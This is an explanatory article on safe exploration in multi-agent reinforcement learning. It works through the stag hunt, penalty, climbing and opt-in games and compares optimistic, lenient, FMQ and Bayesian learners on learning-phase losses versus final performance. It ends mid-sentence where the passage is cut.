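# Safe exploration and learning-phase performance in multi-agent reinforcement learning

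## What several learners pay for exploring together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be anything that observes and acts, such as a program playing a card game, a warehouse robot, or the controller of a set of traffic lights. The field combines reinforcement learning, which developed around a single learner, with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of its research concerns the behaviour agents end up with, but agents can also cause damage or perform poorly while they learn. Robots that have not yet learned to work together collide, and a team that botches a joint manoeuvre may receive less reward than if no one had tried it. Safe exploration means keeping such damage and lost reward within acceptable limits during learning.

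### One agent

At each step, a single learner observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that sets which action the learner takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The learner does not know beforehand which actions lead to high rewards, so it has to try them.

Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is the discounted return:

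r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give two equivalent readings of γ: the agent puts less weight on later rewards, or the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, as when a battery may fail. Under the second reading, the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which gives a rough planning horizon of 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still matter, since at γ = 0.95 a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its full value.

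A Mars rover example in the same textbook shows how much the best policy can depend on γ. The rover must return to base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, which earns +10 half the time and ends in a wreck (−10) the other half. Or it can take a longer route, losing 1 for each day of driving and running some risk of getting stuck, to collect the +10 at the end. At γ = 0.95, the expected return is 4.1 for the long route and 0 for the slope. At γ = 0.5, the long route's expected return falls to −0.03, so the best policy is to take the slope. Because changing γ alone changes the best policy, Albrecht and colleagues treat it as part of the problem statement rather than as a setting for tuning the algorithm.

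Many learners store what they find out as Q-values. Q(s, a) is the discounted return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects the stored value a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward r plus the best value available in the new state s′) and its old one. The learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could keep repeating the first action that worked, so the usual rule, ε-greedy, has it act at random with a small probability ε. These random actions are the simplest form of exploration, and some of them will be bad.

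### Several agents

With several agents, the reward and the next state depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. The simplest games, called matrix games, have no changing state, only a table of payoffs for each joint action. An equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much worse than others for every agent.

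Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), distinguished two kinds of learner, and the field still uses their distinction. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint-action learner keeps values for joint actions, along with beliefs about what the others will do. The joint-action learner represents more information, but its table grows quickly as agents are added. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

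That growth affects how quickly a team learns. Albrecht and colleagues put two agents on an 11-by-11 grid with two items to collect, one of which both agents must collect together. Two independent learners improved faster than a central controller that learned values for joint actions, because each learner had 6 actions to try in each state, while the controller had 36. Both arrangements ended at the same optimal joint policy, which clears the grid in 13 steps, so comparing only the final policies would miss the difference in learning speed.

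Exploring with other agents is harder than exploring alone, partly because the other agents are learning too. Their policies are part of each agent's environment, so the environment changes whenever they update. The usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning assume a fixed environment. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, analysed how this noise feeds back into coordination games. They found that under ordinary risk-neutral learning the cooperative equilibrium is unstable even when it yields much higher rewards than the alternative, and that cooperation collapses permanently once a partner's unpredictability crosses a threshold determined by the game.

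One agent's exploration also distorts another's estimates of how good its own actions are. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, that is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten. An independent learner averages over the other agents' actions without observing them. If it plays rock against scissors and wins, then plays rock against paper and loses, it estimates rock's value as zero, which is wrong in both cases. In a team, it can also be unclear which agents earned the reward. If two robots lift a box while a third tugs uselessly at its side, and all three receive +1, the reward reinforces the third robot's tugging.

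A good joint action can look bad while partners act at random. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters goes after a stag or a hare. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each; if they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter nothing. Against a partner who picks at random, the stag averages 2 and the hare 2.5. The stag is the better choice only if the partner goes for it more than two times in three, and early in training no partner does. Both agents therefore start to favour the hare, which makes it an even better choice for the other. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this pattern as relative overgeneralization: agents settle on a poorer equilibrium because they adapt too cautiously to noisy partners. The effect is stronger in the penalty game, where miscoordination (a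 joint action whose parts do not fit) brings a penalty as well as a missed reward.

### Two scores for one learner

A convergence proof shows where the joint policy ends up given unlimited data. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the agents perform in the meantime. Learning-phase performance is the reward the agents earn, and the harm or rule violations they incur, while they are still learning. Final performance is how well their policies do once learning and exploration have stopped.

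Final performance is easier to measure than performance during learning. Researchers freeze the policy, switch off random actions, and average the return over many episodes. The standard learning curve repeats this test at intervals during training, so it leaves out the losses from exploratory actions and does not show the return the agents received while learning.

The simplest measure of performance in the learning phase is the sum of all rewards collected during training, with or without discounting. Regret compares that sum with what was attainable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the expected reward of the best policy for the environment minus the learner's expected reward over the same number of steps.

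Harm has to be measured separately from reward, because a learner can earn a high reward while causing harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, sets a limit on each episode's cost and reports the average excess during training as a fraction of that limit. A score of 0 means the learner never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means it exceeded the limit by an average of 50%. *CSPO* (2026) also measures how often a learner is over the limit and how long it takes to get back under. However, it starts measuring frequency only after 30% of the training budget, which omits the period when a new learner knows least.

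These measures can rank the same two learners in opposite orders. Suppose two teams train for eight rounds in a game where the best joint action earns a reward of 5. Team A sticks to a dependable choice, while Team B keeps attempting the best joint action, failing badly at first but eventually mastering it.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, rounds 1 to 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −4, −4, 0, 0, 3, 5, 5, 5 |
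| Total reward | 16 | 10 |
| Discounted total (γ = 0.9) | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Regret | 24 | 30 |
| Rounds with a loss | 0 | 2 |
| Reward per round, frozen policy | 2 | 5 |

Team A does better on every learning-phase measure but worse on final performance. Discounting widens its learning-phase lead because Team B's losses come first. If both teams then play on forever with their frozen policies, which team has the higher discounted total from the first round depends on γ. Team B is ahead at γ = 0.9 (23.9 to 20) and far behind at γ = 0.8 (2.2 to 10), so the break-even discount factor is between these values.

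The numbers in this example are made up, but Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that a version of the conflict exists for one agent choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. They compared cumulative regret, the shortfall that builds up during testing, with simple regret, the shortfall of the one option the agent finally recommends. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret the agent must risk. To keep losses low, an agent should try inferior options only rarely, a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. To make the most reliable recommendation, it should try every option a fixed share of the time. These results apply to long runs; with small or moderate numbers of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies with low cumulative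 regret can also give the better recommendation.

Experiments with larger systems show the same split. Tomilin and colleagues trained single simulated robots for 500 million steps per run and compared four safe-learning methods on both scores. The method that learned fastest on average also broke the cost limit most during training on seven of the eight tasks. When a humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, all four methods were within the limit at the end, but three had broken it during training and the fourth had barely learned to run.

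Caution can also speed up learning. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learner that drew the boundaries of the unsafe region conservatively had no violations in training and learned faster than the other learners tested, probably because it had less space to explore. One of the others eventually overtook it, but committed violations. Restricting exploration can therefore help or hurt in either phase, depending on what the restriction rules out.

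### When the learning phase counts

Bubeck and colleagues contrast two cases. In a medical trial for a severe disease, doctors test treatments on the patients who need a cure, so every wrong choice during the trial does harm. A cosmetics firm tests face creams in a separate phase, and only the product it finally sells matters much. As in the medical trial, mistakes made during learning matter for robots that learn on real equipment or among people, and for any system that keeps learning after its release.

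Mistakes during training matter less in simulation, where a robot that falls over wastes only computing time. A run of 500 million steps in *CRAX* can take 13 minutes on one graphics processor. But unsafe behavior learned in simulation can persist. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a robot arm without regard for safety and then switched to safe methods, all but one of the methods still exceeded the cost limit at the end.

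At the other extreme, some mistakes cannot be undone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two possible environments and a trap from which the agent cannot escape. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret in one of the two grows in proportion to time. No learning method can avoid this, because the step that reveals which environment the agent is in may also trap it. Guarantees of safe exploration therefore depend on something the learner has in advance, or on an initial period in which it may do limited harm. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee that depends on such a period. After an estimation phase in which each policy may exceed the safety limit by a bounded amount, with high probability every policy the agent runs while exploring is safe.

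### Two ways to restrict exploration

One way to help a team avoid failed attempts is to let it try only coordinated actions, which are joint actions whose parts have been matched by a shared rule, a signal or a learned convention. For example, traffic can keep to the left or the right as long as everyone chooses the same side, so countries set a rule instead of leaving drivers to find the side by trial and error.

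A coordination rule helps only if all agents follow the same one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of an older language model, GPT-3.5, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). When the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 for copies without this training.

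The other way is to let the agents experiment freely but give them a safe fallback, an action or policy that has an acceptable result whatever the others do or is known to keep the system safe. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and one, unable to tell what the other intends, stops. Stopping delays that driver by half a minute and works whether the other goes, waits or hesitates. In the stag hunt, the fallback is to hunt hare, which guarantees a payoff of at least 2. Engineers can also build the fallback into the controls. A shield, for example, checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones.

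Both restrictions change what the agents can learn. A team confined to coordinated actions avoids mismatches, but it sees only the combinations its rule permits. A team with a fallback can retreat from a bad joint action at any time, and while its members still act partly at random, retreating often looks like the better choice based on their own data.

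## The penalty and climbing games: why learners settle on the safe action

Claus and Boutilier tested independent and joint-action learners on two small games that researchers still use as benchmarks. Each game has two agents with three actions each, and both agents always receive the same reward. The agents play the game repeatedly, starting with no knowledge of the payoffs. The games are hard because an agent that tries for the best joint action risks a large penalty, while a safer action carries no penalty.

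### The payoffs

This is the penalty game, where k is zero or a negative number:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

The team earns 10 if both agents play a or both play c, and k if one plays a and the other plays c. Action b is safe because the team earns 2 if both agents choose it and 0 if only one does. All three matching pairs are equilibria.

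The climbing game has a single best joint action:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents play a, they earn 11, but if one plays a while the other plays b, they lose 30. Action c never brings a loss. The equilibria are both agents playing a and both playing b. Both playing c isn't an equilibrium, because Agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

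### How a random partner hides the best action

At the start of learning, each agent's partner acts more or less at random. In the penalty game, the average rewards against such a partner are:

- Action a (or c): (10 + 0 + k)/3 = (10 + k)/3
- Action b: (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3

The safe action looks better when 10 + k is less than 2, or k is below −8. At k = −100, action a averages −30.

An independent learner's Q-values move toward these averages. A joint-action learner might seem better placed, since its table shows that a earns 10 with a matching partner. But to choose an action, it has to combine the table with its beliefs about the partner:

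EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b′) × Pr(partner plays b′)

If the partner has been acting at random, this gives (10 + k)/3 again.

Action a becomes more attractive as the partner plays it more often. Suppose the partner plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c. The expected payoff is then 10p + k(1 − p)/2 for a and 1 − p for b. At k = −10, a is the better choice once p exceeds 38%, not far above the 33% of a random partner. At k = −100, p has to exceed 84%.

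*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the corresponding averages for the climbing game. Agent 1's are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Agent 2's are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both agents begin by favoring c.

This is relative overgeneralization, as in the stag hunt. Fulda and Ventura use the term "action shadowing" for a slightly broader version of the problem in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*.

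Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) point out in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that relative overgeneralization can shift a search from the best solution toward a robust one, and that some problems call for robustness. In the penalty game at k = −100, b is the better action if the partner will always be erratic, and is a mistake only if the partner will eventually stop being erratic.

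### What happened in the 1998 experiments

Claus and Boutilier's agents used Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is the temperature. At a high temperature, the agent chooses almost evenly among its actions, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest value. The temperature falls over time, so the agents explore a lot at first and less later.

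Claus and Boutilier first compared the two kinds of learner on an easier game, in which matching earns 10 and failing to match earns 0. Averaged over 100 trials, the joint-action learners were slightly more likely to coordinate after any given number of rounds. Claus and Boutilier explain that the joint-action learners' extra knowledge helps little because each agent still averages its joint values over its beliefs, which gives it roughly the values that an independent learner would have learned directly.

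In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier varied k between 0 and −100 and measured how often joint-action learners reached one of the two best equilibria, again over 100 trials, at two cooling speeds. The learners succeeded less often as the penalty grew, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. At k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that the agents would settle on action b, because once one agent favors b, the other's best reply is also b.

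That conclusion depends on how fast the agents' temperature falls. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners at k = −100 for 3,000 rounds, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor each round. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the share that found a best joint action was 0% with a factor of 0.9, 62% with 0.99 and 97% with 0.997, but fell to 73% with 0.998. Slow cooling probably helps because it gives the penalty time to rule out either a or c. If one agent happens to play a slightly more often than c, the penalty makes c start to look much worse than a to the other agent.

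But the slow cooling that gives the best final performance earns far less over the whole trial than playing b from the start. Random play at k = −100 averages about −20 per round. With a cooling factor of 0.997, the temperature stays above 100 for about 1,300 rounds, and the agents act almost at random throughout. They lose roughly 25,000 in that time and can win back at most 17,000 in the remaining 1,700 rounds. Two agents that always played b would have earned 6,000.

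The climbing game gets its name from the route the agents take. In the run that Claus and Boutilier plotted, which lasted about 2,500 rounds, the agents moved through three joint actions:

1. Both agents begin by playing c, which earns 5.
2. Agent 1 keeps exploring and finds that b earns 6 against a partner who plays c, so it switches.
3. Agent 2 sees that its partner now plays b, and it switches to b as well, which earns 7.

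The climb ends at 7 because reaching 11 would require both agents to switch to a in the same round, and an agent that switches alone turns a reward of 7 into a loss of 30. Each step of the climb also takes longer than the last because exploration is fading. Joint-action learners also need a lot of new evidence to overturn old beliefs. For example, Agent 2 has to see Agent 1 play b many times before it stops expecting c.

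Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely end up in an equilibrium if learning rates and exploration decline in the right way and the agents keep sampling every action. That equilibrium may not be the best one. In later tests of the climbing game, ordinary independent Q-learners found the best joint action in only 12% to 17% of runs, even after tuning.

### Optimistic agents

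If learners settle on the safe action because they average over a partner's mistakes, one remedy is to average less. Claus and Boutilier proposed three ways for joint-action learners to do this, all using MaxQ(a), the reward for action a if the partner responds with the best match. In the penalty game, MaxQ is 10 for actions a and c, and 2 for b.

- *Optimistic Boltzmann* selects actions by MaxQ alone.
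- *Weighted optimistic Boltzmann* multiplies MaxQ by the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that the partner will make the matching choice.
- *Combined* adds a share of MaxQ to a share of the ordinary expected value. In the experiment, each had a weight of one half.

The tests used k = −10 and tracked the average reward over the last ten rounds, which reflects both the penalties the agents took and where they ended up. Agents using ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes settled on a reward of 10 and sometimes on 2. The purely optimistic agents did badly because they avoided b but valued a and c equally, whatever their partner was doing, so their choices kept clashing. The weighted and combined versions both reached a best equilibrium every time, and the combined version earned more along the way.

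The combined rule works because an agent's beliefs about its partner can break the tie between a and c. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will play c 60% of the time, and a and b 20% each. The expected value is −4 for a and 4 for c. Averaging each with its MaxQ of 10 gives 3 for a and 7 for c, so the agent chooses c. None of the three rules weighs the penalties against the later gain, though Claus and Boutilier noted that agents who discount the future heavily might do better to stay put.

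Fulda and Ventura's algorithm, Incremental Policy Learning, also uses joint values to set a target. Whenever an agent's reward is at least the highest value in its table, it becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. They tested the algorithm on random games with five actions per agent and five equally good equilibria. When the agents first acted at random until their values converged, they consistently learned to coordinate. When they learned values and policies at the same time, they sometimes settled on actions before their value estimates were accurate enough to identify the best joint actions.

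### Optimism without seeing the partner's actions

Those methods require each agent to observe what the other does. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how independent learners can be optimistic too. In a matrix game, their algorithm, distributed Q-learning, has two rules:

1. For each of its own actions, the agent stores the highest reward it has ever received and ignores anything lower.
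2. The agent changes its preferred action only when another action has a strictly higher stored value.

In the climbing game, Agent 1 ends up with stored values of 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, and Agent 2 with 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. The second rule resolves the tie in the penalty game. If the agents first earn 10 by both playing a, both adopt a in that round, and neither switches when c later earns 10 as well. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds optimal policies when rewards and transitions are deterministic. In tests by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, reported in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, it succeeded in every run of both games.

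The number of penalties agents take before they first play a together depends on how they explore. Suppose two optimistic learners in the climbing game have settled on b before ever playing a together, and each acts at random in 10% of rounds. Each then plays a once in 30 rounds on average, so they play it together once in 900. Over those 900 rounds, they can expect 56 penalties of −30 from rounds in which one plays a and the other plays b. If both acted entirely at random, they would need only 9 rounds on average and would expect two penalties. The cautious explorers earn more per round while they search (4.4 against −3.4), but they take far more penalties before they first play a together.

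Random rewards cause a different problem for optimistic learners. In a variant of the climbing game, the joint action in which both agents play b earns 14 or 0 with equal chance, so it still averages 7. An optimistic learner stores the 14, which is more than the 11 it gets from a, and settles on b. In the same tests, distributed Q-learning found the best joint action in only 7% of runs on this variant.

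In larger tasks, learners that ignore penalties can incur many more of them. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a prey on a grid where moves sometimes went astray. A capture earned 10, while colliding or attacking without support brought a penalty of 50. In the last 1,000 test trials, with exploration switched off, optimistic learners received 6,109 penalties and made about 25 captures per trial. Hysteretic learners, which lower their estimates more slowly than they raise them but still take some account of penalties, received 3,333 penalties and made about 40 captures per trial. Ordinary Q-learners received the fewest penalties, 2,325, but also made the fewest captures.

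Another experiment measured rewards during learning. A surface of 270 small actuators had to push an object to a goal without letting it touch two of the edges, and each touch incurred a penalty of 50. The optimistic learners did not learn to avoid those edges and collected low total rewards. Hysteretic learners performed much like ordinary ones, but their rewards rose more slowly because they also tended to give penalties less weight.

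### Counting how often the best reward comes up

Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for a form of optimism that could cope with some noise. Their heuristic, called FMQ for "frequency maximum Q-value", keeps the ordinary Q-value and adds a bonus to it when the agent chooses an action:

E(a) = Q(a) + w × F(a) × Rmax(a)

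Rmax(a) is the highest reward the agent has received for action a, F(a) is the share of tries that produced it, and w sets the size of the bonus. In the climbing game, with w = 10 and a partner that acts at random, Agent 1's action a earns its maximum of 11 in a third of tries, so it scores −6.33 + 10 × ⅓ × 11 = 30.3. Actions b and c score 17.7 and 18.3. In the noisy variant, the maximum for b rises from 7 to 14 but comes up half as often, so b still scores 17.7.

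Kapetanakis and Kudenko found that agents using this heuristic almost always converged on the best joint action, even with high penalties for miscoordination. Matignon and colleagues confirmed this in their FMQ study for the two original games and the variant with one noisy payoff, where the agents succeeded in all 500 trials of each. They also found that the agents must play almost randomly for a long time before they start to coordinate. In the climbing game, random play loses 3.4 per round on average, while two agents that always play c earn 5.

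With a constant 10% exploration rate instead of this schedule, FMQ's success rate in the climbing game dropped to 23%. The drop came from how FMQ counts tries and best rewards. An agent might play action *a* many times before its partner happens to match it. When the reward of 11 arrives, the count of best rewards restarts at one, but the count of tries keeps its old total. The frequency falls to almost zero, so *a* loses its bonus just when it has earned the highest reward. Restarting both counts together brought the success rate back to 100%.

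### Lenient agents

Low rewards carry different information at different times. Early in training, they mostly reflect a partner who is still experimenting, but later they are better evidence about the action itself. The lenient learners of Panait and colleagues therefore start out optimistic and gradually become more critical:

1. Each action has its own temperature, which starts high and falls by 0.5% every time the agent picks that action.
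2. If a reward is higher than the agent's current estimate for the action, the agent always updates the estimate.
3. If the reward is lower, the agent usually ignores it while the action's temperature is high, and takes it into account more and more often as the temperature falls.

Over 10 sets of 1,000 runs, the lenient learners found the best joint action in 99% of runs of the climbing game and in all runs of the penalty game at k = −10. They also succeeded in 94% of runs of a harder climbing game in which nearly every payoff is random. FMQ succeeded in only about 40% of runs of that game, even after Panait and colleagues tuned it extensively.

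In that harder game, the agents incur a second round of penalties as they become less lenient. Both at first overrate b because it sometimes earns 14. As they play it more, they become less lenient toward it and lower their estimate of its value, so they start trying other actions again. The resulting penalties lower all their estimates. The estimate for action a recovers because the agents have tried it less and are still lenient toward it, and the penalties decline once both prefer it.

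*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) revised the algorithm and compared it with earlier ones, with each method tuned for each game. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs that ended on an optimal joint action.

| Method | Penalty game | Climbing game | Climbing, one noisy payoff | Climbing, nearly all payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
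| Ordinary Q-learning | 100.0 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Distributed (optimistic) Q-learning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 25.6 |
| FMQ | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 38.9 |
| Revised lenient learning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 90.2 |

These figures cover only final performance. Wei and Luke say they were interested in the quality of the result rather than speed, and they gave every method as many rounds as the slowest one needed, 15,000 for these games. Lenient learning tended to be slow because its temperatures have to fall first.

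### The same games in deep learning

The methods so far store their values in tables, while deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks. In 2020, Papoudakis and colleagues included matrix games in a benchmark for deep reinforcement learning systems. Many of these systems use value decomposition. During training, they estimate the value of a joint action by combining a separate score for each agent. After training, each agent acts on its own score.

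The simplest version adds the scores together, and it suffers from relative overgeneralization. No sum of two separate scores can reproduce the climbing game's payoffs. If the system uses least squares to fit the sum to rewards from random play, each agent's scores rank its actions by average reward, so both agents choose c. Later versions combine the scores more flexibly.

*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of value decomposition. Estimating future reward by taking the highest of many noisy values tends to select one that is too high by chance, and the possible error grows with the number of agents. QSIM starts from the joint action that looks best and lists the alternatives in which only one agent acts differently. It then averages their values, giving more weight to actions whose predicted effects resemble those of the original choice.

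Li and colleagues report that QSIM performs better and more stably than the original methods on benchmarks that include matrix games. However, QSIM corrects only the estimate of future reward. In a single-state game, the future is the same whichever joint action the agents take, so the correction by itself doesn't change which action ranks highest. Any improvement in the climbing game would have to come from steadier training rather than from a fairer valuation of action a.

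*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each agent read the other's policy. A language model reads the partner's source code, writes the agent's policy as a short program that responds to it, and revises the program using the rewards from trial games and the results of software tests. The agents then swap roles and repeat the process. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination matrix games and a grid task in which agents gather food together.

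Reading the partner's code removes the need to average over its random actions, but if the partner's program in the climbing game always plays b, the best response is still to play b. A conditional program can get the agents out of this equilibrium, such as one that plays a if the partner's code shows that it will do the same, and b otherwise. An agent facing that program can switch to a without risking the loss of 30.

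## The opt-in game: how the discount factor decides whether coordination is worth learning

Optimistic and lenient learners pursue the best joint action regardless of how many penalties they incur along the way. The discount factor determines whether this is sensible. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) studies agents that can anticipate a coordination problem and choose whether to engage with it or avoid it. Its opt-in game is simple enough to calculate the discount factor at which learning to coordinate becomes worthwhile.

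### The game

Two agents receive the same rewards and play the game over and over. Each play takes three steps:

1. Agent 1 opts in or out. Agent 2's action has no effect at this point.
2. If Agent 1 opted in, each agent picks action a or action b. If Agent 1 opted out, their actions at this step make no difference.
3. The team earns 10 if the two actions matched, loses 10 if they didn't, and earns 6 if Agent 1 opted out. The game then starts again.

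Opting out is the safe fallback. The two best plans are to opt in and then both play a or both play b, but the agents cannot know which plan their partner has in mind. If each picks at random, they match half the time and earn 0 on average. In a single play, Agent 1 should therefore opt out and take the 6. In a repeated game, agents that match once can repeat those actions and earn 10 every time.

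Boutilier's method extends value iteration, a standard way to calculate the best policy when the rules of the game are known. It adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the game's state, so that "at step 2, not yet matched" and "at step 2, already matched" are separate states with their own values. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007) describes the result for agents that choose at random until they match and then keep to the matching choice. They should opt in and accept a few failures if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and otherwise opt out immediately.

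### The break-even point

To find out how close to 1 is close enough, suppose for simplicity that γ applies once per play rather than once per step. Let V be the value of opting in when the agents have not matched yet. Half the time they match and earn 10 in this play and every later one. The other half, they lose 10 and face the same choice again one play later:

V = ½ × 10/(1 − γ) + ½ × (−10 + γV)

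Solving for V gives

V = 10γ / ((1 − γ)(2 − γ))

Opting out in every play is worth 6/(1 − γ), so opting in is better if 10γ > 6(2 − γ), which simplifies to γ > 0.75.

| γ per play | Value of opting in | Value of opting out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 81.8 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 980 | 600 |

A quicker way to derive 0.75 is to compare the loss from a failed attempt with the gain from a match. A failed attempt leaves the team 16 worse off, because it loses 10 and gives up the 6. A match gains the team 4 per play until the game ends. At even odds, an attempt is worthwhile if the total gain from a match exceeds 16. If γ is the chance that the game continues after each play, then at γ = 0.75 the game lasts four plays on average, for an average total gain of 16.

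A failure leaves the agents where they started, so if one attempt is worth making, so is the next. On average, they fail once before their first match and need four successful plays to make up the loss. But one pair in eight fails at least three times, which puts it at least 48 behind a pair that always opted out. It then needs at least 12 successful plays to catch up.

In the original game, discounting applies at each of the three steps, so the condition becomes γ³ > 0.75, or γ above about 0.91. Even an agent with γ = 0.9 should opt out.

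### Larger penalties and longer odds

The same calculation works for any penalty L and any chance p of matching on one attempt. Opting in pays if

γ > 1 − 4p / ((1 − p)(6 + L))

Two agents that each choose at random among n equally good ways to match will match with probability 1/n. The table gives the break-even discount factor per play.

| Penalty for a mismatch | 2 ways to match | 3 ways to match | 10 ways to match |
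|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.972 |
| 30 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

Even with no penalty, very impatient agents should opt out, because they still forgo the guaranteed 6 when an attempt fails. A low chance of matching can matter as much as a heavy penalty. Agents must be more patient with ten ways to match and a penalty of 10 than with two ways to match and a penalty of 100.

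Larger teams are also less likely to coordinate by chance. If five agents must all pick the same one of two actions, a random attempt succeeds one time in 16, and the break-even discount factor at a penalty of 10 rises from 0.75 to 0.983. The game would have to last 60 plays on average for coordination to be worth learning this way.

A higher reward for opting out also makes learning less worthwhile. If the reward were 9, a match would gain only 1 per play and a failure would lose 19, so γ would have to exceed 0.947 for learning to be worthwhile. If it were 2, the threshold would drop to 0.333.

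### Should agents always aim for the best equilibrium?

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this trade-off to criticise the optimistic methods of the time, including those of Lauer and Riedmiller and of Kapetanakis and Kudenko. These methods push agents toward the best equilibrium without counting the reward lost before they reach it. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier pointed out that the methods' stated goal was discounted reward, which gives the most weight to the early period when these losses occur.

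They also conceded that the criticism depends on the measure. If the measure is average reward per round over an unlimited future, a team in the opt-in game that fails a thousand times before its first match still averages 10, because a fixed loss averaged over ever more rounds approaches zero. By that measure, all methods that are sure to reach the best equilibrium are equally good, and all of them beat opting out.

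Chalkiadakis and Boutilier answer in a footnote that a finer measure, bias optimality, might still count against the optimistic methods. Bias optimality separates policies that have the same long-run average by comparing the total reward they gain or lose on the way to it. A team that matched after one failure would rank above a team that needed a thousand. But a team that never learned to match would rank below both, so bias optimality favors learning with few failures over staying with the fallback. A team can justify never trying to coordinate only if it discounts future rewards or the game will end.

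### A learner that weighs the cost

The break-even formula assumes that the agents know the payoffs and the odds of matching. Real learners know neither at the start. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore proposed a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to everything it is unsure about and revises them after each observation. It works as follows:

1. *Beliefs about the game.* For every joint action in every state, the agent counts how often each reward and each next state has followed. The counts start from a prior, which represents what the agent assumes before it has any data. An outcome's probability is its share of the total count.
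2. *Beliefs about the partner.* The agent also assigns probabilities to the strategies its partner might be using and updates them whenever it sees the partner act.
3. *Valuing an action.* The agent adds up the reward it expects now and the discounted value of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards.
4. *Choosing.* The agent takes the action with the highest value and never acts at random for the sake of exploring.

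If b stands for the agent's current state and beliefs, and b′ for its state and beliefs after the next observation, the third step is

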